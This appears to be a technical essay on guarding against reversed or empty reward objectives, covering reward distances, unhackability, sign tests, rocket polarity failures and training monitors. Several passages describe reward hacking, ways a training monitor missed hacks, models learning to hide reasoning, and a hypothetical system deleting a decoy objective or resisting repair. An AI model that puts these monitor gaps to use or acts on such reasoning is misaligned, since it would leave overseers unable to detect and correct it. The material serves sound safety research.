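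In the hospital example, if all three actions have equal weight, every permutation of the scores is at least 0.5 from R by either measure. A threshold of 0.4 therefore excludes all of them as well as −R, and with STARC it also excludes the constant. With other scores, a permutation can fall within the threshold if it only swaps similar scores. If waiting scored 0 and the wrong drug −0.1, swapping them would move the objective by only about 0.01.

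A small distance also limits regret, including in environments the designers have not seen. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong objective is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards, γ is the discount, and K grows if the best policies often visit situations that had little weight in the comparison. The bound is loose. For the hospital robot, it says nothing useful until D falls to a few hundredths.

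In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, whereas EPIC guarantees neither limit. Across 49,152 pairs of objectives in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC.

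They also estimated distances for a simulated robot arm, where the intended objective was to reach a target. Their scale ran from 0 to 2.

| Objective compared with the intended one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same objective with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| A second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Negated | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first should have been 0 and the last 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error at the low end to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. Estimates like these can identify the most suspicious of several objectives, but relying on a fixed threshold would be risky.

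People can easily omit the sign condition when they restate these results. Gleave and colleagues prove that multiplying either objective by a positive number does not change the distance between them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) restates this for all real numbers, which would put R and −R at distance 0. The mistake is only in the restatement, since the correlation formula still gives a distance of 1.

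### Correlation under a reference policy

A distance covers behaviour that may never occur. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set a weaker requirement. They call an objective a reasonable proxy, or stand-in, if its correlation r with the true objective is positive over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. The reference policy might be ordinary human driving, or a language model before reinforcement learning. They wrote this definition with the inverse in mind. Optimising −R makes the true reward fall, but they argue that this is not reward hacking, because −R was never a good proxy.

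The verdict on a permuted objective depends on the reference policy, as the hospital robot shows.

| Objective | r if the reference picks all three actions equally often | r if the reference gives the right drug 80% of the time and otherwise waits |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 |
| −R | −1 | −1 |
| Constant | Undefined | Undefined |
| Right drug and wait swapped | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wait and wrong drug swapped | 0.5 | 1 |

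An objective can correlate highly with R and still be unsafe to optimise. The reference policy in the last column never gives the wrong drug, so an objective that scores the wrong drug at +100 and agrees with R about everything else also has a correlation of 1. A perfect optimiser of that objective would give the wrong drug every time.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise departures from the reference. They prove that for any policy π that does only things the reference policy sometimes does,

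true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the reference policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. χ² is the average, over actions drawn from π, of the action's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy, minus 1.

Suppose the proxy is the objective with the right drug and waiting swapped, and the reference picks all three actions equally often. A robot that always waits has a proxy gain of 10/8.16 ≈ 1.22. It waits three times as often as the reference, so χ² is 2, and with r = 0.5 the penalty is √(0.75 × 2) ≈ 1.22. The penalty cancels the proxy gain, so the guaranteed true gain is 0. This equals the actual gain, since waiting and choosing at random are both worth 0 under R.

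The χ² term restrains a system more than the KL penalty used in the GPT-2 run. Confining a model to text it would normally write once in 22,000 attempts gives a KL of only 10 but a χ² of about 22,000. The χ² penalty is still the same for an objective and its negation. Only the requirement that r be positive connects the system to what people want.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings with a misspecified proxy. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

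| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not trained |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

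With the penalty, the proxy led to a better result than the reference policy in every setting. But these figures are for the best of several penalty weights, and picking that weight required the true reward.

### Comparing the system with doing nothing

Designers could instead require that the system leave people no worse off than if it were switched off. Turner's non-obstruction extends this test to a range of goals people might have. If being switched off is worth 0, the robot with R passes with a value of 10, and the robot with −R fails with a value of −10, unless staff stop every wrong drug in time. Any robot that only waits also passes, so the test allows a constant objective with a safe default.

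The test is more demanding when it applies to many goals. Suppose it has to hold both for people who want R and for people who want −R. If the robot behaves the same way for both groups, its value to one is the negative of its value to the other, so both values can be at least 0 only if they are exactly 0. To pass the test and be useful, the robot has to behave differently depending on what people want, for instance by accepting their corrections.

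Requiring strict improvement on a reference policy also excludes robots that do nothing. If the reference is to wait, the robot's value must be above 0, so a constant objective with a waiting default fails. A perfect optimiser of −R always fails because it has the lowest possible value. An imperfect optimiser of −R can pass if the reference is bad enough. For example, a robot that gives the wrong drug nine times in ten and the right one otherwise has a value of −8, which is better than a reference that always gives the wrong drug. The reference should therefore be at least as good as doing nothing.

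### Unhackable objectives

An objective is unhackable with R if no change of policy raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other. Requiring this excludes −R but allows a constant objective. Constants can be excluded by also requiring that the objective assign different values to at least two policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues show that this added requirement greatly restricts which objectives qualify.

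Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room.

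This stops being true once the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 point under both objectives. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic half the time, is worth 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true objective. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore lowers the proxy value and raises the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities, then any two unhackable objectives rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them is trivial.

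The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies of equal value form flat sheets in the space of these frequencies. If the sheets of two objectives cross at an angle, a small step between them raises one value and lowers the other. If the sheets are parallel, the two objectives rank policies in the same order or in opposite orders, and a pair with opposite orders is hackable.

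In the hospital example, consider an objective that scores the right drug at +10, waiting at +5 and the wrong drug at −10. It ranks the three actions correctly, but it disagrees with R about a policy that gives the right drug 60% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. This mixed policy scores higher than waiting under R (2 versus 0) and lower under the other objective (2 versus 5). A non-constant objective is unhackable with R only if it scores waiting exactly halfway between the two drugs.

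So a designer who excludes both the inverse and the constant in this way has in effect required the intended objective, apart from changes that don't affect how it ranks policies. Specifying that objective takes more than the log₂(n!) bits needed to rank n outcomes, because the spacing between their scores also has to be right. The result is no weaker if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

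Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats policies the proxy underrates as seriously as policies it overrates, although training is much less likely to find the underrated ones. In their example, an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable pair does not necessarily lead to hacking.

### The finite case and its correction

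Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose from only a finite list of policies, any objective R has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to R. Their proof follows a continuous path from R to −R, which reverses every comparison between policies. Because the policies' values change continuously along the path, two policies must tie before their order can reverse. The first objective on the path with a new tie has not yet reversed any comparison, so it is unhackable with R.

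Suppose the hospital robot's only policies are the three pure actions. Raising the score for waiting to match the score for the right drug gives +10 for the right drug, +10 for waiting and −10 for the wrong drug. This objective never reverses R's ranking of two policies, and the wrong drug never scores highest, but a robot that only waits scores as high as one that gives the right drug.

The path must avoid trivial objectives, or the first tie might be among all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) points out that such a path does not always exist. Skalse and colleagues had assumed only that at least two of the policies differ in how often they take each action, but their proof also needs the policies' frequencies not to lie on a single line.

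Suppose the robot can always give the right drug, always give the wrong one, or toss a coin between them. The coin toss scores halfway between the other two, so the ranking depends only on how the right drug scores against the wrong one. Any other objective ranks the three policies as R does, ranks them in reverse, or ties them all. Every path from R to −R passes through the complete tie, so the partner that the theorem guaranteed does not exist. The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight, and the corrected theorem holds in most realistic cases. But in the excluded case only an objective's sign matters, and comparing the right drug with the wrong one is enough to determine it.

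*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same reasoning to a system's predictions. A system that plans with an inaccurate model of the world can rank two policies in the wrong order even with the right objective. On a rich set of policies, any two non-trivial models that produce different rankings will put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper then counts a reversal only if the difference between the two policies is larger than some tolerance ε under both models. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a discount of 0.9, and errors of at most 0.001 in the predicted probabilities, no reversal is larger than about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

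Designers could allow the same tolerance when they compare objectives, though the paper does not do this. They would first have to put all objectives on the same scale. At ε = 5, the tolerance catches −R, because R and −R disagree about the two drugs by 20 points each. But it misses −R divided by ten, under which the drugs differ by only 2 points, even though this objective leads to the same behaviour as −R.

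### What each guarantee allows

The table applies each guarantee to the hospital robot, assuming that the robot optimises its objective perfectly, waits if all options tie, and acts without anybody intervening. "Yes" means that the objective meets the guarantee.

| Guarantee | R | −R | Constant | Right drug and wait swapped | Wait and wrong drug swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the right drug above the wrong one | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
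| Regret of at most 40% | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| EPIC distance below 0.4 | Yes | No | No value | No | No |
| STARC distance below 0.4 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Positive correlation with R when all actions are equally common | Yes | No | No value | Yes | Yes |
| No worse than being switched off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strictly better than waiting | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unhackable with R | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
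| Unhackable with R, and prefers something | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All nine guarantees exclude −R. The ones that exclude the most besides −R also require the most knowledge of R.

### Repairing a flawed objective

Designers can also start from an objective that may be wrong and correct it with feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designers' original reward function and learn a correction g to add to it. Each round has three steps:

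1. Train a policy on the current objective.
2. Ask people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy.
3. Adjust g so that the corrected objective agrees with their answers.

Many adjustments g would fit the same answers. The method keeps g close to zero wherever the original objective already agreed with people. Where the objective disagreed with them, the method mainly lowers the score of the run they rejected, because most known cases of reward hacking come from objectives that score some bad behaviour too highly.

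Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the total regret of a version of the method with extra exploration grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The average regret per round therefore falls by a factor of about ten between round 100 and round 10,000. For the version they tested, they prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

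That second result requires strong assumptions, including that every possible comparison between runs is answered without error, based on how far each run falls short of the best behaviour. It also guarantees only "at least as good", not strictly better.

The difference matters if the original objective is −R. The paper does not test this case, but we can apply the method to the hospital robot, assuming error-free answers. If the reference policy is to wait, the robot first hands over the wrong drug, and people prefer waiting. The method lowers the score for the wrong drug from +10 to below 0, so waiting now scores highest. The robot then behaves exactly like the reference, so further comparisons provide no new information. The repair stops the robot from giving the wrong drug, but the right drug still scores −10, below waiting.

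Suppose instead that the reference policy gives the right drug half the time and otherwise waits. After the first round, the wrong drug scores less than either alternative and the robot waits. In the next round people prefer the right drug to waiting, so the score for waiting falls below −10 and the robot hands over the right drug. The reference policy has to show people the behaviour they want at least some of the time, but it doesn't have to be a good policy.

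Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato settings, using simulated answers that favoured the run with the higher true reward. The repaired objectives led to better policies than the reference policy in all four, and the method matched or beat every alternative for a given number of comparisons. This also held when the reference policy was randomly initialised. In the insulin setting, however, training longer on the repaired objective eventually made the policy worse.

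They also show that, under the assumptions of the second result, the repaired objective is unhackable with respect to the true one if we consider only the trained policy and the reference policy. This requires only that the repaired objective not reverse the true objective's ranking of these two policies. Feedback can achieve this because it is a much weaker condition than unhackability over all policies.

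### How much the designers have to know

One objection to all these guarantees is that anyone able to check them would already know the intended objective and could simply give it to the system. This is largely right about the most demanding ones. Calculating a distance from R or verifying unhackability over all policies requires R itself. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward "is rarely possible outside of benchmarks". They suggest grouping the objectives that different methods have learned, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. But if all the methods learned from the same reversed labels, they would all agree on −R.

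The objection is much weaker against guarantees that need only the sign or a comparison with a baseline. A nurse can say that a cured patient is better off than a poisoned one without being able to score every outcome on the ward. Similarly, even a rough description of R is enough to distinguish it from −R. Gleave and colleagues show that EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. Since R and −R are 1 apart, an approximation within 0.2 of R must be at least 0.8 from −R.

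Such a check has to be independent of the error it is meant to find. If a program calculates both the robot's objective and the approximation from the same reversed variable, −R will pass the check.

A single comparison also doesn't rule out partial reversals, where only some terms of the objective have the wrong sign. Suppose the objective is the sum of ten terms, for health, comfort, cost and so on. The signs can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but ten comparisons are enough to find the right combination if each changes a single term and keeps the others fixed. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each term, which is the harder part of specifying an objective.

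## Tests that would catch a reversed or empty objective

A nurse's judgement of two drugs reveals the sign of the hospital robot's objective only if somebody compares that judgement with the robot's scores. Language model developers already run such tests on reward models, though mainly to rank the models by quality.

### Scoring examples already known to be good or bad

The simplest test uses pairs of answers that people have already judged. In *RewardBench*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, a reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. If a model gets 80% of the pairs right without any ties, its negation gets the other 20% right.

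A constant objective gives both responses in every pair the same score. Its accuracy is 50% if the test counts a tie as half a win, but it would be 0% on RewardBench, which requires the preferred response to score strictly higher. A developer who mistook that 0% for a perfectly reversed objective and negated the model would still have a constant. The test should therefore count ties separately.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 93.6% on RewardBench in February 2026, so the negation of that model would score 6.4%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor that uses new prompts from people. Models score about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original, according to the conference abstract, which calls the benchmark *RewardEval*. The January 2026 results in Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* range from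 56.5% to 76.3%.

Most questions in RewardBench 2 have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25%. A negated model gets a question right only if the original model ranked the good answer last. If the original was mediocre, the negated model could score close to 25%, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model that gives every answer the same score and breaks ties at random. Questions with one good answer and one bad one are better for finding sign errors, because the scores of a model and its negation are equally far from 50%, on opposite sides.

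### How many comparisons are enough

A large number of human labels can determine the sign of an objective, even though individual labels are often wrong or inconsistent. In OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, two labellers on the sentiment task chose the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

Suppose each label is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the reward model always prefers the better answer. We accept the model's sign if it agrees with more than half of the labels. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the chance of rejecting a correct model:

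P(error) ≤ exp(−2n(0.6 − 0.5)²) = exp(−0.02n).

This falls below one in a million when n is at least ln(1,000,000)/0.02, or 691 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the chance of accepting the negated model is also below one in a million.

The test needs ln(1/δ)/(2m²) comparisons, where δ is the acceptable chance of error and m is the distance between the expected agreement and the cut-off. To exclude a constant as well, we move the cut-off to halfway between 50% and the agreement we expect from a correct model. This halves m and quadruples the number of comparisons. The table uses a δ of one in a million and assumes that errors in the model and the labels are independent.

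| Reward model right | Labels right | Expected agreement | Agreement if negated | Comparisons to exclude −R | Comparisons to exclude a constant too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 691 | 2,764 |
| 80% | 60% | 56% | 44% | 1,919 | 7,676 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 77 | 308 |
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 29 | 116 |

The last row shows the advantage of easy examples. People will rarely mislabel a pair made up of a cheerful sentence and an obscene one, and a working reward model will rarely get it wrong, so 29 pairs are enough to exclude −R. Difficult pairs are useful for measuring quality, but checking the sign with them takes more pairs.

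These figures hold only if the labels are independent, and real labels often share a source of error. Labellers may all misread the same instruction, or a script may swap the "chosen" and "rejected" columns when it loads the file. If the script has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, the chance of a wrong verdict stays at about 1 in 1,000 however many comparisons the test uses. A person can find this error by reading a few of the loaded pairs.

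### From the training signal to behaviour

The reward model in the GPT-2 accident could have passed all of these tests, because the error was in how the program assembled the training signal. To find it, the team would have had to score the labelled pairs with the assembled signal and check that cheerful text still scored higher than obscene text.

Even a correct signal can produce reversed behaviour if the training algorithm minimises it instead of maximising it. As a last test, developers can therefore train a copy of the model briefly and check whether the good answers have become more likely relative to the bad ones.

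Developers should also train a second copy of the model on a negated signal. If both copies' scores rise, as the gains from random rewards suggest they might, the test is measuring something other than the objective.

Testing only the behaviour leaves a different gap, because two reversed signs can cancel. If a labelling error negates the reward model and the training algorithm also minimises reward instead of maximising it, the trained system can behave as intended and pass the test despite both errors.

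| Reward model | Training algorithm | Test of the reward model | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Maximises | Pass | Good |
| Negated | Maximises | Fail | Reversed |
| Correct | Minimises | Pass | Reversed |
| Negated | Minimises | Fail | Good |

The system in the last row works until an engineer corrects its reversed reward model, which moves the system to the third row. Developers therefore need to test both the individual parts and the full system, and to repeat the full-system test after any change that affects a sign, including a repair.

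### Two rockets that steered the wrong way

Aerospace engineers have long dealt with the same problem. They use polarity tests to check that each sensor and actuator responds, and that it responds in the right direction. Two launch failures show how a reversed part can pass many other checks.

In July 2013 a Russian Proton-M rocket crashed about 33 seconds after lift-off. Three of its sensors measured how fast the nose swung left or right, and a technician had fitted all three upside down. According to Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013), the official commission found that the existing ground checks and tests could not have detected the mistake.

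*Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (Zak, 2013) describes the safeguards that failed. Electrical checks found nothing because every circuit worked. The control system could ignore one faulty sensor by comparing it with the other two, but here all three gave the same wrong reading. Pins on the mounting plate should have prevented incorrect installation, but a technician could force the sensors into place without lining them up, and the colour-coded cables still reached the right sockets. The technician, a supervisor and a quality inspector had all signed the assembly log.

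The commission's head said the sensors were in good order, TASS reported, so testing them on a bench would not have found the error either. Somebody would have had to turn them in a known direction after installation and check the sign of the reading.

A simplified model shows why a reversed sensor is worse than a dead one. Let ω be the yaw rate, and suppose the rocket steers against whatever rate it measures, with strength k. The yaw rate then changes as follows:

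- With a correct sensor, dω/dt = −kω, so the swing dies away.
- With a dead sensor, dω/dt = 0, so the swing continues unchanged.
- With a reversed sensor, dω/dt = +kω, so the swing grows exponentially.

Suppose the steering strength k is 0.5 per second and the rocket starts by turning at 0.1 degrees per second. After ten seconds, it turns at 0.0007 degrees per second with correct steering, 0.1 with no steering and 14.8 with reversed steering. Stronger steering makes the reversed rocket lose control faster, just as a more competent optimiser of the negated objective, −R, does more harm.

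Europe's Vega rocket failed after its upper stage ignited on flight VV17 in November 2020, losing two satellites. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) reports the independent commission's finding that a misleading assembly procedure led to inverted electrical connections, which reversed steering commands. The tests between assembly and final acceptance missed the error because some prescribed checks did not match the requirements they were supposed to verify.

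Arianespace, which operated the launch, told SpaceNews that commands for one actuator had gone to the other. That is a permutation, but a permutation can contain a reversal. Suppose the two actuators steer at right angles, so that

dω₁/dt = −kω₂ and dω₂/dt = −kω₁.

Adding and subtracting the equations shows that ω₁ + ω₂ decays as intended but ω₁ − ω₂ grows exponentially, as it would with a reversed sign. A test that sends the same command to both actuators would miss the swap, so engineers have to move them one at a time.

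Young and Novack (2017), in *Lost in Translation*, a NASA presentation on testing whole systems, list other cases. Some of them follow.

| Spacecraft | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo lunar module, about 1968 | Interface document and simulator both wrong, so the engine swivelled the wrong way | Fixed before flight after an integrated test |
| Delta Clipper, 1993 | Sign error in the control loop | Caught by hanging the vehicle like a pendulum and letting it steer |
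| TERRIERS, 1999 | Reversed command to a magnetic steering device | Spacecraft lost |
| TIMED, 2001 | Reversed magnetic steering and misaligned sun sensors | Fixed in software after launch |
| Genesis, 2004 | Deceleration switch fitted backwards | Parachute failed to open |

Because of a design error, a switch on Genesis was backwards. The team had planned a centrifuge test that would have shown this, but replaced it with an inspection of the drawings.

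Young and Novack estimate that if an error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and an integrated test misses 1 in 100 such errors, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000. This multiplication is valid only if the test doesn't contain the same mistake as the system it checks. The Apollo simulator did contain the same mistake, so a control system that performed perfectly in simulation would have steered the real engine the wrong way.

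### Stopping a run that has gone wrong

Tests before training can miss an error, so developers also need a way to notice one during training. An Andon cord like the one the OpenAI team proposed after the GPT-2 accident works only if labellers see the model's recent output, recognise that something is wrong, and can report it.

The GPT-2 labelling task had no separate button for reporting that a whole set of continuations was unacceptable. If all four were obscene, labellers could only pick the least obscene one.

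The paper also recommends a training schedule that would weaken the cord. Labellers would judge a batch of text, and the model would then train against a fixed reward model until the next batch. This makes the software simpler, but nobody would see the model's output between batches unless the team also sent people samples during training.

An automatic stop can halt training while everyone is asleep, but it needs a measure that doesn't depend on the faulty reward signal. When the objective is reversed, the recorded training reward rises steadily because the model is getting better at what the program rewards, so a graph of it would look healthy.

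For the GPT-2 run, a separate program could have checked 100 continuations at regular intervals and stopped training if ten or more were sexually explicit. If 1% of continuations were normally explicit, fewer than one check in ten million would give a false alarm. If that figure had risen to 30%, the program would almost certainly have stopped the run. But the developers would have to know in advance what kind of bad output to count. A more general check would track a fixed set of good and bad answers and stop training if the bad ones became more likely relative to the good ones.

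A stop must also work at the moment it is needed. Zak reports that the Proton's control system signaled a failure 12.7 seconds into the flight, but the rocket could not shut down its engines during the first 42 seconds. This delay was deliberate, so that a failing rocket would fly clear of the launch complex. A training run is easier to stop safely, because developers can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. A corrigible system would let them do the same after deployment.

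Developers have begun to use language models to monitor training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a run in which GPT-4o read a more advanced model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. GPT-4o found reward hacking and bugs in the training environments in time for the team to fix them during the run.

Anthropic tested its training monitor for a 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks in the test often enough to raise a severe alert. One hack it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. The monitor missed another because the prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. A monitor that judges behaviour by the prompt's instructions could likewise miss a sign error if those instructions were also reversed.

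### Whether anybody would notice

Some researchers think a full reversal is too obvious to survive development. A system that starts with no skills and trains on −R usually fails to learn, and it would be visibly incompetent for a long time before it could hide anything. The GPT-2 case partly supports this view, since the error was obvious as soon as the team looked at the output. The argument is weaker for models that, like GPT-2, learn most of their skills before reinforcement learning begins, because they can pursue a reversed objective competently from early in the run. Even so, a chatbot that gave the worst answer it could to every question would fail almost any evaluation before release.

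Others point out that training errors persist, sometimes through several models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a technical error had given its reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, in about 7.8% of episodes, the later Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

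The reward code received an input it should not have had. This was not a sign error, and nothing suggests that the code rewarded bad answers over good ones. The case is relevant because the program assembled the training signal incorrectly, as in the GPT-2 accident.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger of the two errors it describes. If 8% of inputs are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one faulty input. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the earlier, separate error, which exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6.

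Redwood Research also suggests automatically changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. Developers could adapt this test to look for reversed signs by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one and checking that the reward falls.

*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports a similar mistake. A new automated system found that OpenAI had accidentally graded the chain of thought in past training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in people's ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research mostly agreed in its review of the evidence, but noted that OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out a 1% change in their verdicts, and that even a small effect could matter over a very large training run.

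The two views are about errors of different sizes, and both are plausible. A full reversal changes almost everything a model does, while the exposed reasoning had effects so small that specialists had trouble measuring them. A reversal in only some of the training environments would have an effect between these two. Suppose the reward has the wrong sign in 8% of a model's environments. If performance falls by 10 points in those environments and rises by 10 points in the rest, the average still rises by 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 8.4 points, so a team that looks only at the average would think the run had succeeded.

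This kind of error is more likely than a full reversal to reach a released model. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for rewards that do not match the prompt. It found and fixed numerous problems this way but acknowledges that the process did not catch every faulty environment in time.

Developers could test the sign of the objective in each environment separately. Testing 1,000 environments with 29 clear pairs each would take 29,000 comparisons. If the verdict for each environment has at most a one in a million chance of being wrong, the chance of any wrong verdict is at most 1 in 1,000.

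## Designs in which a reversed sign does less harm

Tests can miss a reversed sign, so designers may also want to limit the damage it would do. The damage depends on what the intended objective ranks last. For the hospital robot, that is a wrong drug, but for an objective that covered everything people care about, it would be whatever people dread most. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued that the first very capable AI systems should not contain such an objective.

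### The argument for keeping a distance

Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Let V be a function that scores every outcome exactly as human values would. The argument has five premises.

1. To maximise V, a system needs a way to score every outcome by V, including those worse than death.
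2. A system that maximises −V can use the same scores. It differs only in a sign.
3. When designers make mistakes, they tend to end up with a design close to the one they intended.
4. Outcomes worse than death are a narrow target. Most simple objectives, pursued without limit, would merely kill everyone.
5. These outcomes are so bad that it is worth reducing even a tiny probability of them.

Yudkowsky concludes that an early system should be far in design from anything that would aim at such outcomes. The fourth premise makes this practical. Designers can keep a system far from −V by leaving V out, though they cannot keep it far from causing ordinary extinction, because any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it.

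The third premise is the most open to challenge, because a bad design is not likely just because it is close to a good one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a calculator that returns 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that returns −34, and that people simply try to prevent the error. The argument for doing more than that depends on how much harm the error could do.

### A decoy for an inverted system

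A seemingly easy fix is to give the system the objective U = V + W, where W assigns a very low score to something meaningless, such as pieces of paper with a particular string of characters on them. If the sign of U flips, the system fills the universe with those pieces of paper. This would still kill everyone, but the outcome would be no worse than a universe filled with paperclips.

Suppose a machine controls 100 units of resources and can spend each on helping people flourish, on tormenting them, or on printing the pages, which kills people. V scores these at +1, −10 and −1 per unit, and W subtracts another 100 for each unit spent on pages. The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.

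| Objective | Flourishing | Torment | Pages | What the machine does | Total by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V + W (intended) | 1 | −10 | −101 | Helps people flourish | +100 |
| −V − W (both negated) | −1 | 10 | 101 | Prints pages | −100 |
| −V + W (only V negated) | −1 | 10 | −99 | Torments people | −1,000 |
| V − W (only W negated) | 1 | −10 | 99 | Prints pages | −100 |

The decoy works in the second row but fails in the third, where only V has the wrong sign. W still discourages printing pages, so the machine pursues torment. People raised this problem when they discussed the idea online in 2020. The decoy also adds a danger, shown in the fourth row. If only W has the wrong sign, the machine kills everyone even though V is correct.

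W protects only against an outer flip, whereas impact penalties and Hudson's bonus for accepting correction protect only against an inner one, because they stop working if their own sign is reversed. One way to make V and W flip together is to train a single reward model on both, with labellers rating a meaningless phrase below everything else. Any bug that negated the model's output would then negate both terms, although mislabelled examples could still reverse V alone.

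W also has to grow with the number of pages. If only the first unit counted, the inverted machine would print one unit of pages and use the other 99 for torment, for a total V of −991.

### Why a system might delete the decoy

Yudkowsky described the decoy in order to reject it. A capable system may be able to rewrite its own objective or build a successor with a different one. It would infer that nobody has a reason to print the pages unless its objective mentions them, so the surest way to prevent the printing is to leave W out of its successor's objective.

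Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sign of the successor's whole objective flips.

| Successor's objective | Expected score by V + W | Expected score by V |
|---|---|---|
| V + W | 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,100 = 89.8 | 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 100 = 99.8 |
| V | 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9 | 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9 |

The designers care only about V, so they want the successor to keep W. But the system maximises V + W, and the huge penalty that attracts an inverted machine to the pages also gives a correct machine an incentive to delete W.

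Yudkowsky suggests a patch: choose an event that nobody cares about but that would otherwise happen at least once. Suppose one such event would lower the score by 100 points and the machine can prevent it with one unit of resources. If the successor keeps W, the expected score by V + W is about 89. If it drops W, it lets the event happen and the score is about −1, so the system keeps W. The designers have to set the weight of W carefully, or the system will neglect people to prevent the event.

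In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann points out that a system might also replace W with another decoy, since it now cares about W. Baumann does not consider this insurmountable, and suggests making the system value keeping its objective as it is, but does not discuss how this would affect corrigibility. Hudson's corrigibility theorem would not apply, because it covers only goals that do not refer to the system's own goal. If V alone were reversed, the system would also have a reason to resist repair.

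Baumann also suggests updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that is best overall instead of deciding afresh at each moment. If acting as though W mattered is the best policy for V, such an agent will act that way without rewriting its objective.

### Threats against a system's values

Yudkowsky had a second reason to keep V out of early systems. If somebody wants to extort a system that maximises V, the most effective threat is to bring about the outcome with the lowest value under V. Building such a system could therefore make that outcome more likely, even if the sign of V is correct.

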